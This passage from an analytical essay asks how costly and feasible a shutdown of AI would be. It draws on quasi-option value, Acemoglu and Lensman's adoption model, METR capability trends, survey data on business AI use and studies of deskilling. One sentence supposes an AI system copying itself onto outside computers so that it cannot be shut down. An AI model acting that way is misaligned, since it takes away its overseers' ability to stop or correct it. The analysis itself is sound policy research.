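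*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that societies have controlled the risks of new technologies better than Collingridge's dilemma suggests. Regulators often understood these risks early, because the harm came from familiar things such as smoke or toxic waste. They tended to lose the first political fights, then win as pollution grew and controls got cheaper. Nuclear power and aviation were harder to understand, but a small number of competent organisations ran them and could build in several layers of protection. The article compares the roughly 4,000 early deaths that researchers project from radiation after Chernobyl with an estimated 13,200 deaths from coal-fired electricity in the United States in 2010 alone.

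These successes are only partly reassuring about shutdown. In most of them, regulators made a technology cleaner or safer while people kept using it. Governments began to clean up cars after millions of dirty ones were already on the road, but nobody had to take the cars away. The article also accepts that catching up late works only if the damage doesn't suddenly become irreversible. It finds that risks are hardest to manage when they come from new mechanisms, from how people respond to a technology, or from capabilities that are broad and poorly defined, and AI has all three problems.

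### What it is worth to keep a way back

Waiting to learn more has a value that ordinary cost-benefit calculations can miss. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed this for projects that damage the environment. Developers who wait to flood a valley can still flood it later, but if they flood it now and it turns out to have been valuable, nobody can restore it.

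The same reasoning applies to an organisation deciding whether to give up its fallback. Suppose a tax office uses AI for its casework and could disband the trained staff who would otherwise take over. Disbanding them saves £10 million this year. By next year the office will know whether the AI is reliable. If it is (an 80% chance), disbanding saves another £60 million over the following years. If the office has to withdraw the AI (a 20% chance), having no staff costs it £100 million.

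If the office disbands the staff now, it can expect to gain 10 + 48 − 20 = £38 million. If it waits a year, it gives up the first £10 million, learns which situation it is in, and disbands the staff only if the AI is reliable. It can then expect to gain 80% of £60 million, or £48 million. Waiting is better by £10 million, even though acting now would also be profitable.

An office that ignored the chance to learn would value waiting at only £28 million, because it would assume that next year's decision had to rest on today's information. Economists call the missing £20 million the quasi-option value. Traeger (2013) explains in *What's the Option?* that the gain from acting now has to exceed the quasi-option value plus the value of being able to act later without having learned anything, which is £28 million in this example.

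Waiting is not always right. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) stress in *Quasi-Option Value* that an irreversible step can still be the best one if it brings enough immediate benefit. If disbanding the staff saved £30 million in the first year instead of £10 million, the tax office should do it now. The OECD points out that waiting also requires something to learn, and that the costs of a policy can be as irreversible as the harm it prevents. A shutdown that bankrupted the AI companies or destroyed the models' weights would be much harder to undo than one that kept the weights in storage.

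Sometimes people can learn what they need to know only by going ahead. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where companies may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil. This strengthens the case for starting at once, though perhaps only by drilling a few wells. Some of AI's harms may also be discoverable only by deploying it, because they depend on how large numbers of people use it. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) proposes that regulators should be able to require a limited trial of a new system and then decide whether to release or withdraw it. This works only if withdrawal is still feasible after the trial, which is a reason to hold trials where the old way of working stays in place.

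Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* argues that for anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible, the case for radical efforts to keep governments' options open is overwhelmingly strong. Arrow and Fisher's argument alone does not support so strong a claim. It shows that options are worth more than they seem, but each one still has a cost. The tax office has to pay its spare staff every year, and whether that is worthwhile depends on numbers that differ between organisations.

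### How fast to adopt when some uses can't be undone

The MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman work out what this reasoning implies for a whole economy in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, many sectors can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to cause a disaster, and if it does, some of the sectors using it cannot switch back and keep suffering the damage.

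A sector should switch when the extra output it would gain now exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back if a disaster occurs. That loss depends on how likely a disaster still seems, how soon it might come, how likely the sector is to be unable to switch back, and how bad the damage would be. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance that a disaster will ever happen and assume that, if it does, it will take 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, that chance falls to about 8%. As it falls, more sectors should switch, so adoption should begin slowly and speed up later.

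In their example, half of the sectors using the new technology can't switch back, and the damage is between one and five times the sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new one improves by 2.6% a year, the economy should take about 40 years to adopt it fully. If it improves by 3.8%, it should take almost 60.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and when most of the benefits lie in the future, waiting a few years sacrifices relatively little. If the damage is small enough that the technology is worth using even after a disaster, faster improvement should instead speed up adoption.

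Faster capability gains could therefore, in principle, go with a later last date for shutdown, because a careful society would respond to them by adopting more slowly. Companies in the model would do the same if they expected to bear enough of the damage. Usually they would bear only part of it, so they would adopt too fast. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of social media platforms, which might profit from AI-generated disinformation that was disastrous for democracy. They suggest sector-specific taxes on using the technology, or a temporary ban in the sectors where it could do the most harm.

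The 0.5 in their example is the chance that a sector can't turn the technology off at all, whereas the s of 0.5 used above measures how much work would go undone after a shutdown. The example also keeps this chance the same however long a sector has used the technology. If people gradually forgot the old methods, switching early would be riskier than the example implies, and the case for going slowly would probably be stronger.

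The assumption that no news is good news fits AI badly, because the next AI model may be able to do things that no earlier one could. We therefore learn less about that model from two years of AI without bad news than we learn about a drug from twenty such years of its use. Acemoglu and Lensman list other simplifications: people in their model don't mind risk for its own sake, adopting the technology neither adds to the danger nor helps anyone learn about it, and nobody can keep the technology while preventing its misuse. If regulation could prevent misuse, they say, faster adoption might be best.

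### What the model leaves out

The model of shutdown costs counts only the loss of work that AI was doing. But a shop that uses no AI still has to close if the payment system fails, so the loss could be well above a × s. It could also be lower if people postponed work and caught up later. Some losses from outages and bans have been measured, and those measurements are a better guide than any formula. The model also spreads the loss evenly over the year, although the first week would probably be the worst and later losses would depend on how long it takes to replace an AI system.

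A single value of s averages over large differences between sectors. Suppose again that 30% of output runs through AI. For half of that output, nearly everything has a fallback and s is 0.1, while for the other half s is 0.9. Turning off all the AI would still reduce output by 15%, but turning off only the AI in the first half would reduce it by 1.5%. A government could do that early and cheaply, though whether it would help depends on which AI systems were dangerous.

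Fallback also changes over time. If people lose skills as they use AI more, s will rise along with a. The value of s also depends on which systems someone turns off, and it is much lower for one company's newest model than for all AI.

The model measures the loss against what the economy produces with AI, and people would probably judge it that way too. But if AI had made a country 30% richer and a shutdown then cost it 15% of its output, it would still be about 10% richer than before AI. Its people could afford that loss, though they could not have afforded a similar fall from their earlier standard of living. If they refused the shutdown, the reason would more likely be political than economic.

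Finally, every calculation here assumes that the systems will stop when someone turns them off. An AI system that had copied itself onto thousands of outside computers might be impossible to shut down even while a was still close to zero.

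## How quickly new capability turns into use

The model used an invented speed of adoption. The real adoption lag, the time between a capability becoming available and its wide use, varies between industries. In 2026 AI systems improved much faster than most businesses adopted them, with software development the main exception.

### What the best models can do

The most widely cited measure of AI capability comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. AI models then attempt the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

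The length of tasks that AI models can finish, measured by how long the tasks take a person, rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The last estimate was very rough, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already do some of the hardest tasks METR had. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year.

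The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human timings. Errors as large as the differences between individual people could make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. However, equal multiples of the horizon don't represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that AI systems have only slightly more trouble with 30-minute tasks than with 2-minute ones, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

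ARC-AGI-3 measures whether an AI can work out an unfamiliar game without instructions. People can solve all of its games. When the ARC Prize foundation launched the test in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard setup, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. It scored 99.9% on a setup that also preserves the model's earlier reasoning. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the one that preserves reasoning. Models therefore went from almost complete failure to human level, or close to it, in eight months.

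Both tests use purpose-built exercises. OpenAI has data on real work, because its researchers hand tasks to AI agents every day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of tasks agents completed unaided rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. Success rates varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

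The generation of models that can do a week's work on METR's tasks half the time still fails more than half the time on an afternoon's work at OpenAI. The gap is wider if users want reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting in the agents' favour for ambiguous or impossible requests. The estimates people extrapolate from METR's chart are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure.

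METR gives several reasons to expect such a gap. Its tasks are self-contained and a computer can check the answers, whereas most jobs involve other people and have no clear test of success. The people it times are also new to the project and take longer than an employee who knows it well, so a "two-hour task" is closer to what a new hire could do in two hours.

Models are weaker still at work that needs judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a trial in which METR asked models to design new tests of AI. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, although the newest models came close to useful and models a year earlier had clearly fallen short. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard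 Epoch expects of its employees.

Performance on real work matters more than the headline numbers for whether AI can be shut down. A manager who has to check everything an AI produces still needs someone able to check it, and that person could take over the work if the AI were turned off. But performance on real work is improving too. OpenAI's success rate on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months.

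### How many businesses use AI, and how much

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows that the share that had rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. At its recent pace, METR's time horizon would have grown more than sevenfold over the same months. On the model's S-curve, the rise in business use corresponds to a growth rate of about 0.5 a year instead of 0.8, and the share would take almost nine years to go from 10% to 90%. The survey counts businesses rather than output, so it is only a rough guide to integration.

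Larger firms are more likely to use AI, so the share of firms using it understates the share of workers those firms employ. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) reports that, averaged over recent surveys, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI. According to The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, Census researchers found that 18% of firms used AI around the start of 2026, but those firms had 32% of the employees. In the European Union, Eurostat's annual survey found that 20% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024.

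Other surveys give figures two or three times as high. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of their firms used AI. A US Chamber of Commerce survey found that 66% of small businesses did, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026). Part of the difference probably comes from how the question is worded, since a firm where one person occasionally asks a chatbot for help might count as a user in one survey but not in another. The sample matters too, because the Census Bureau's includes many very small firms.

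Working hours give a better idea of how much people use AI. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, or about 4% of a 40-hour week. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming estimated that in August 2025, 5.7% of US working hours involved generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), up from 4.1% nine months earlier.

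If these hours are a fair stand-in for the share of output produced with AI, that share is about 5%. Turning off all AI would then reduce output by at most about 5%, half the limit used in the model, even if none of that work had a fallback. The real figure could be higher, because the estimates are from 2025 and early 2026 and because working hours don't capture software that runs unattended, such as a program that sorts invoices overnight. But people could do much of their AI-assisted work without AI, though more slowly, which makes the loss well below 5%.

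Software development is much further along. Simone Daniotti and colleagues estimated that by the end of 2024, AI was writing about 30% of the new Python functions that US programmers posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. Agents that can edit a whole project were not yet widely available. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (Quispe and Xu, 2026) identifies 7.8 million sets of changes on GitHub that name one such agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, as a co-author.

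AI companies are probably the heaviest users. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 working days of work for every eight hours of human labour. In June, they had still been contributing less than the humans. The agents still rarely did high-level planning.

Spending shows how much more intensively people are using AI. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to its securities filing of November 2. Revenue grew about twelvefold while the share of US businesses using AI grew by less than half. Anthropic may have taken some of those sales from rivals, but most of the growth must come from customers who buy much more than they used to. Quarterly growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to about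 47% in the third, and the company's sales are still less than 0.1% of world output.

### Power, finance, health care and government

A shutdown would be most dangerous in services that people can't do without for even a few days. In health care, the share of US businesses using AI rose from 18.1% to 27.6% between November 2025 and early October 2026, and is now higher than in the economy as a whole. These figures include social assistance and don't distinguish clinics that use AI to write up appointments from those that use it to read scans.

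The best evidence on finance comes from a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulate British financial firms. Three quarters of the firms surveyed used AI, but they rated 62% of their uses as low importance and only 16% as high importance. Fully autonomous decisions were involved in 2% of uses. Agents have improved a lot since then, so these shares may have changed.

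Public records mostly list what governments and electricity companies use AI for, not how much of their work it handles. US federal agencies reported more than 1,700 uses of AI in 2024, 227 of which could affect people's rights or safety. The International Energy Agency describes how AI is used to forecast demand, predict the output of wind and solar farms, and find faults on power lines. Grid operators did all of these before they had modern AI, though less well. A list of uses doesn't show whether they could still do them without it, which is what someone considering a shutdown would most need to know.

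### Access, daily use and processes that stop without AI

An organisation depends on AI only if it runs a process that would stop without it. It can have access to AI, or use it every day, without being dependent.

In a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 small businesses, 86% used AI in August 2026, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). Among the firms that used AI, 63% used it daily, most relied on ordinary chatbots, and only 18% used agents (The Tribune, *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses*, 2026). The owners surveyed had all been through the bank's training programme, so they are not typical.

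Even full integration needn't mean that work would stop if AI were turned off. Of the owners who used AI, 84% said it hadn't changed the size of their workforce, so in most of these firms the people who did the work before are probably still there. In the Census research, two thirds of the firms that used AI did so mainly to help people with tasks, and only 2% reported cutting jobs because of it.

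Many of these businesses would still object to a shutdown, even if they don't depend on AI. In the Chamber of Commerce survey, 78% of users said limiting their access to AI would slow their growth, and 75% said it would hurt their profits. The Chamber lobbies for business and opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, so it had an interest in the answers. Slower growth is also a much smaller loss than having a process stop.

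OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, when OpenAI asked about staff instead, 40% of the team's headcount. If the researchers meant it, losing the agents would hurt a team about as much as losing 40% of its staff, which is a serious loss, though the team could carry on. So the people best placed to turn off a frontier model may be among those with the most to lose from doing so.

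Quispe and Xu followed 5,346 programmers and found that in the month each began using Claude Code, the number of programming languages a person worked in rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9. Some programmers were producing work in languages they had never used before, by describing what they wanted and checking the result. This may be closer to dependence, since they might struggle to maintain that work without the agent, having never had the skill themselves. Quispe and Xu caution that people may start using an agent because they have already decided to take on an unfamiliar project.

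### The case that AI will spread slowly

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known argument for a long lag. It distinguishes between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, people's decisions to use those products, and the changes in organisations and laws that let a whole economy benefit. Methods can improve in months, but organisations change much more slowly, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the slower change sets the pace of AI's effects, whatever the models can do.

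They expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool that Epic, a hospital software supplier, made to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but when researchers checked it in a hospital, it missed two thirds of the cases and sent doctors many false alarms. Hospitals learn from experiences like this to test a system thoroughly before they rely on it, even if it scored well on someone else's test.

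Narayanan and Kapoor also draw on the history of factory electrification. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David asked why electricity took so long to make factories more productive. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s. By 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took about two more decades to reach half.

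A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long iron shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the power from the shafts down to the machines. When owners switched to electricity, they often began by replacing the engine with a large electric motor and keeping the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Machines no longer had to stand near a shaft, so owners could arrange them in the order of the work and use lighter single-storey buildings. They could also stop one machine without stopping the others. These changes required new buildings, new habits and engineers who knew how to design such plants. Owners of serviceable old factories had little reason to tear them down, so the new layout spread fastest in growing industries that were already building new factories. Manufacturing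 productivity then rose rapidly in the 1920s.

AI's effects so far fit this pattern. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of only 1.4% over the next three. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies of AI's effect on productivity and found gains of 20–60% in controlled experiments, 15–30% in workplace trials, and generally less when researchers observed organisations adopting AI outside trials. It also found that conventional companies often change very little about how they are organised, even when individual employees get more done.

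Electrification is a better guide to when AI will raise productivity than to when people will depend on it. A factory owner who replaced the steam engine with a single electric motor gained little output, but a power cut could now stop the whole factory. Factories therefore came to depend on electricity decades before they got most of the benefit. Similarly, a company might replace its customer service staff with a chatbot that is slightly cheaper but no better. Measured productivity would barely change, but the company would have nobody to answer the phones if the chatbot went down. Shutting AI down could therefore become disruptive before AI transforms the economy.

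### Evidence that AI is spreading faster

AI has spread faster than earlier technologies, measured by the number of people who have tried it. Bick, Blandin and Deming found that more than half of American adults under 65 used generative AI in August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release. Personal computers had reached about 20% of people three years after the first IBM PC, and the internet about 30% at a similar stage.

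Narayanan and Kapoor object that such comparisons count someone who asks a chatbot one question a week the same as someone who uses a computer all day. Personal computers were also far more expensive, costing thousands of dollars in the early 1980s, whereas 73% of the AI users in the Goldman Sachs survey used free tools or spent less than $100 a month. People try things more readily when they are almost free, and may also drop them more readily. But AI also spreads quickly because it runs on the computers and internet connections that people already have, and this advantage should last. Factory owners in 1900 had to wait for someone to build power stations and lay cables.

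Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, which is harder to dismiss as customers only trying AI out, though a small number of very heavy users could account for a large part of the increase. At OpenAI, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October, up 62% in a month, and the top tenth each used at least $23,000 worth.

In software, the lag has been short. Quispe and Xu track capability using SWE-bench, a test that asks AI to fix real problems in existing software. The best model solved about 2% of the problems in late 2023. On an easier, checked subset, models solved 33% in August 2024, 49% that October and over 70% by May 2025. Agents that could do this work for ordinary programmers reached the mass market between November 2024 and May 2025, and programmers were adopting Claude Code in large numbers within months. If the capability had arrived a year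 earlier, these programmers would probably have used it almost a year earlier.

AI is unusually easy to adopt in programming, however. Programmers already work on computers, can often test AI's output in minutes, and can undo mistakes. Most of the businesses that the Census Bureau surveys lack at least one of these advantages.

Faster AI progress over the past year does not appear to have sped up business adoption. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* discusses an investigation of Anthropic in which METR estimated that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Willison's charts of the Census data show business use rising steadily in 2026 for firms of every size, without the steeper climb expected if adoption closely followed capability. This is weak evidence, because some of the models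 METR counted were not public, the charts smooth out short-term changes, and any effect might take more than a year to appear. Still, it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view better than the alternative.

### Whether better AI shortens the lag

More capable AI reduces some causes of delay and has little effect on others. It helps most directly by improving reliability. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that a horizon based on 50% success does not measure dependable performance, and many tasks are worth handing over only if the AI almost never fails. As success rates rise, more tasks become worth handing over. The change could be abrupt in any one job. An AI that gets 90% of insurance claims right may save no staff if someone has to check every claim, while one that gets 99.9% right might replace most of the department.

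Cost can delay adoption after a model is good enough. METR has proposed measuring this with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and AI agents achieve the same improvement for the same money. AI is better value only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first trial, which tested six models on speeding up the training of a small language model. The estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Only the more recent GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 produced meaningful gains, which suggests that better models make AI worth buying for larger jobs. Better models can also be expensive to use. The median OpenAI researcher's use, at $2,400 a day, would come to about $600,000 a year at list prices, more than employers pay for almost any member of staff.

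The speed of certification depends much less on capability. In medicine or aviation, regulators want evidence that a system works safely in the conditions where people will use it, and gathering that evidence takes time even if the system is excellent. Rapid progress may even lengthen the wait. If a hospital spends a year testing a model and the supplier then replaces it, the hospital may have to repeat some of the tests. A regulator could shorten the process by accepting evidence from earlier versions, but that would be a policy choice rather than a result of better AI.

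Reorganisation is the hardest to predict. Agents can do some of the work that slows it down, such as connecting old databases or rewriting software. An AI that could do an entire job might also need less reorganisation than one that helps with parts of many jobs. A company could put it in an existing role, much as early factory owners replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. Managers would still have to decide who was responsible for its mistakes, and employees might resist.

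New companies can avoid much of this by building their work around AI from the start, just as new industries built electric factories while older ones kept their shafts and belts. If these companies outcompete established firms, AI could spread through an industry without those firms having to change. Fallback options would also disappear faster than under gradual adoption, because a company that has always used AI has no earlier way of working to return to.

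## How people and organisations lose the ability to work without AI

Companies that still have an older way of working without AI can lose it as skills fade, new staff never learn them, or the people who remember the old method leave. Managers also rebuild software and procedures around the AI. Suppliers may come to depend on AI too, sometimes without their customers knowing. Researchers have run good experiments on individual skills, but there is much less evidence about the other causes.

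### Skills that people never learn

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether programmers learn less when AI helps them. They recruited 52 software engineers, most of them junior, who regularly programmed in Python but didn't know Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that handle several operations at once. The engineers had 35 minutes to write two features with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write correct code on request. All the engineers then took a quiz without AI.

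The engineers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. After a shutdown, people maintaining programs that an AI had written would especially need that skill, because they would never have worked through the code themselves.

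Some AI users learned much more than others. Anthropic, whose researchers ran the trial, reports that the four engineers who left all the coding to the assistant scored 39% on average. Seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65% and took two and a half minutes longer. These groups are small. The engineers also chose their own approach, so the better programmers may have been the ones who asked about concepts.

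*When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a larger trial that gives stronger evidence for the same point. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave AI to some of nearly 1,000 high-school maths students. Students with an unrestricted chatbot did 48% better than the control group on practice problems, then 17% worse in an exam without it. Students with an AI tutor that encouraged them to work through each problem did 127% better than the control group in practice and no worse in the exam.

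### Giving up sooner

People who have got used to AI may also try less hard without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, participants worked through 12 problems on fractions, and one group had a chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set everyone three more problems. People who had lost the chatbot solved fewer of these than the control group and skipped more of them (20% compared with 11%).

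That experiment probably exaggerated the effect. The researchers excluded people who got too few of the first 12 problems right, which removed weak solvers from the control group but kept weak solvers who had copied answers from the chatbot. In the second experiment, they screened everyone with a test beforehand, and the gap shrank and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The third experiment used reading comprehension, and both differences reappeared.

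The table compares these results with those from the programming quiz. The effect size is the gap between the groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary.

| Experiment | People analysed | Score after losing AI | Score of those who never had it | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin, programming | 52 | 50% | 67% | 0.74 |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions (first) | 305 | 57% | 74% | 0.45 |
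| Liu and colleagues, fractions (second) | 585 | 71% | 77% | 0.20 |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 0.42 |

In the second fractions experiment, people who said they had used the chatbot mainly to get answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group.

The participants had used AI for only about ten minutes and took the test immediately afterwards, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day. They also earned the same whether their answers were right or wrong, which gave them little reason to persevere. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) did pay for good work. They asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to solve a business problem, with or without an AI assistant, and then to answer questions about it without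 AI. The people who had used AI did no worse on the questions, but this doesn't show that they could have solved a new problem, because the questions were about the one they had just solved.

### Skills that fade

*Deskilling* means losing a skill through disuse. The most cited evidence for it is a 2025 study of four Polish clinics by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, which Zhou (2025) reviews in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The 19 doctors in the study had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, which are camera examinations of the bowel. Their clinics introduced an AI system that points out possible growths, but the doctors had it only on some days. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI before and after the system arrived. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations.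 In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of 648.

Zhou points out that the patients in the two periods differed, and that the study doesn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, but the drop was not statistically significant. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct study of whether clinicians lose skills this way.

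A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI and 27.2% after they lost it, a difference that could be due to chance. The less experienced doctors didn't get worse either. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect might be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegians never relied on the AI, since they found no more polyps with it than without it.

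Even if the decline in the Polish result is entirely real, the doctors still found adenomas almost four fifths as often as before. A decline of that size would harm some patients, but a hospital could keep offering the examination.

The loss may be more serious after years of complete automation. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When it was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of research on human skills and AI, reports that pilots who fly with automation mostly keep their manual flying skills but get worse at noticing what is happening, diagnosing faults and deciding what to do next. The weakened skills are probably the ones people would need most if an automated system stopped suddenly.

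Not every tool has this effect. The same review cites two analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. But students using a calculator still decide what to calculate, whereas AI can make that decision for them too.

### When experienced staff leave

An organisation can lose a skill even if nobody forgets anything. If a tenth of a team leaves every year and the replacements learn only the AI-assisted method, fewer than half the team will know the old one after seven years.

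Junior staff normally learn much of how to work without AI by asking colleagues. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior software developers, finds that in 12 of 13 accounts, juniors asked AI instead of senior colleagues how to write a piece of code. They still asked colleagues about business rules and the overall design of the software, so some of the knowledge that would be hardest to reconstruct was still passing between people.

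There is little sign so far that AI has driven out experienced workers on a large scale. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites data on 25,000 workers in Denmark showing that two years of chatbot use had no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of 11 exposed occupations. But agents that can do whole jobs might have a different effect than chatbots.

### Work rebuilt around AI

An organisation can also become dependent on AI by taking on more work. For example, caseworkers at a benefits office might use AI to handle three times as many claims as before. If the AI stopped, they might leave two thirds of the claims unprocessed even if they remembered every step of the old process. The office would need more staff to handle the rest.

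Some experienced programmers already find the slower pace of working without AI hard to accept. In August 2025 METR began an experiment that paid developers to do tasks randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. It recruited 57 developers with a median of ten years' experience. A growing share of those it approached refused to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of developers said they kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand.

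METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some developers off. Being reluctant to work without AI doesn't mean being unable to, and these developers had learned their trade long before AI could do it. But if work that took two hours with AI took 20 without it, a company would have serious trouble meeting its deadlines.

### Four days without language models

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of what happens when people who rely on language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, stop using them. The researchers, at the South Korean university KAIST, studied ten frequent users who depended on the models for their work: six students, a DJ, a content creator, a junior developer and a private English teacher. The participants gave up language models for four working days, made at least five diary entries a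 day, and then discussed the experience in interviews.

Some work went undone, and some participants postponed tasks until they could use AI again. One student gave up organising information, which she usually left to AI. She had never done a coding task without ChatGPT, doubted that she could, and said she would not have joined the study if a coding assignment had been due. The junior developer called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug".

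Participants did other work more slowly or less well. They found ordinary search engines laborious to use and often underestimated how long a task would take. The English teacher had to rearrange her schedule or work overtime. Another participant stopped polishing the English in her emails to her professor.

They also got some things back. They understood their work better when they had to construct the reasoning themselves, and felt the results were their own. Having less time made them consider which parts of their jobs mattered most. Many had avoided asking other people for help because they didn't want to be a burden, but two who did ask found people more helpful than AI.

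The study shows that some people already have tasks they can't or won't do without AI. It provides little evidence about how common this is, because the researchers chose people who were likely to struggle. Four days without AI is also short enough that people can postpone many tasks. In a longer shutdown they would have to do the postponed work, but they would also have time to adapt.

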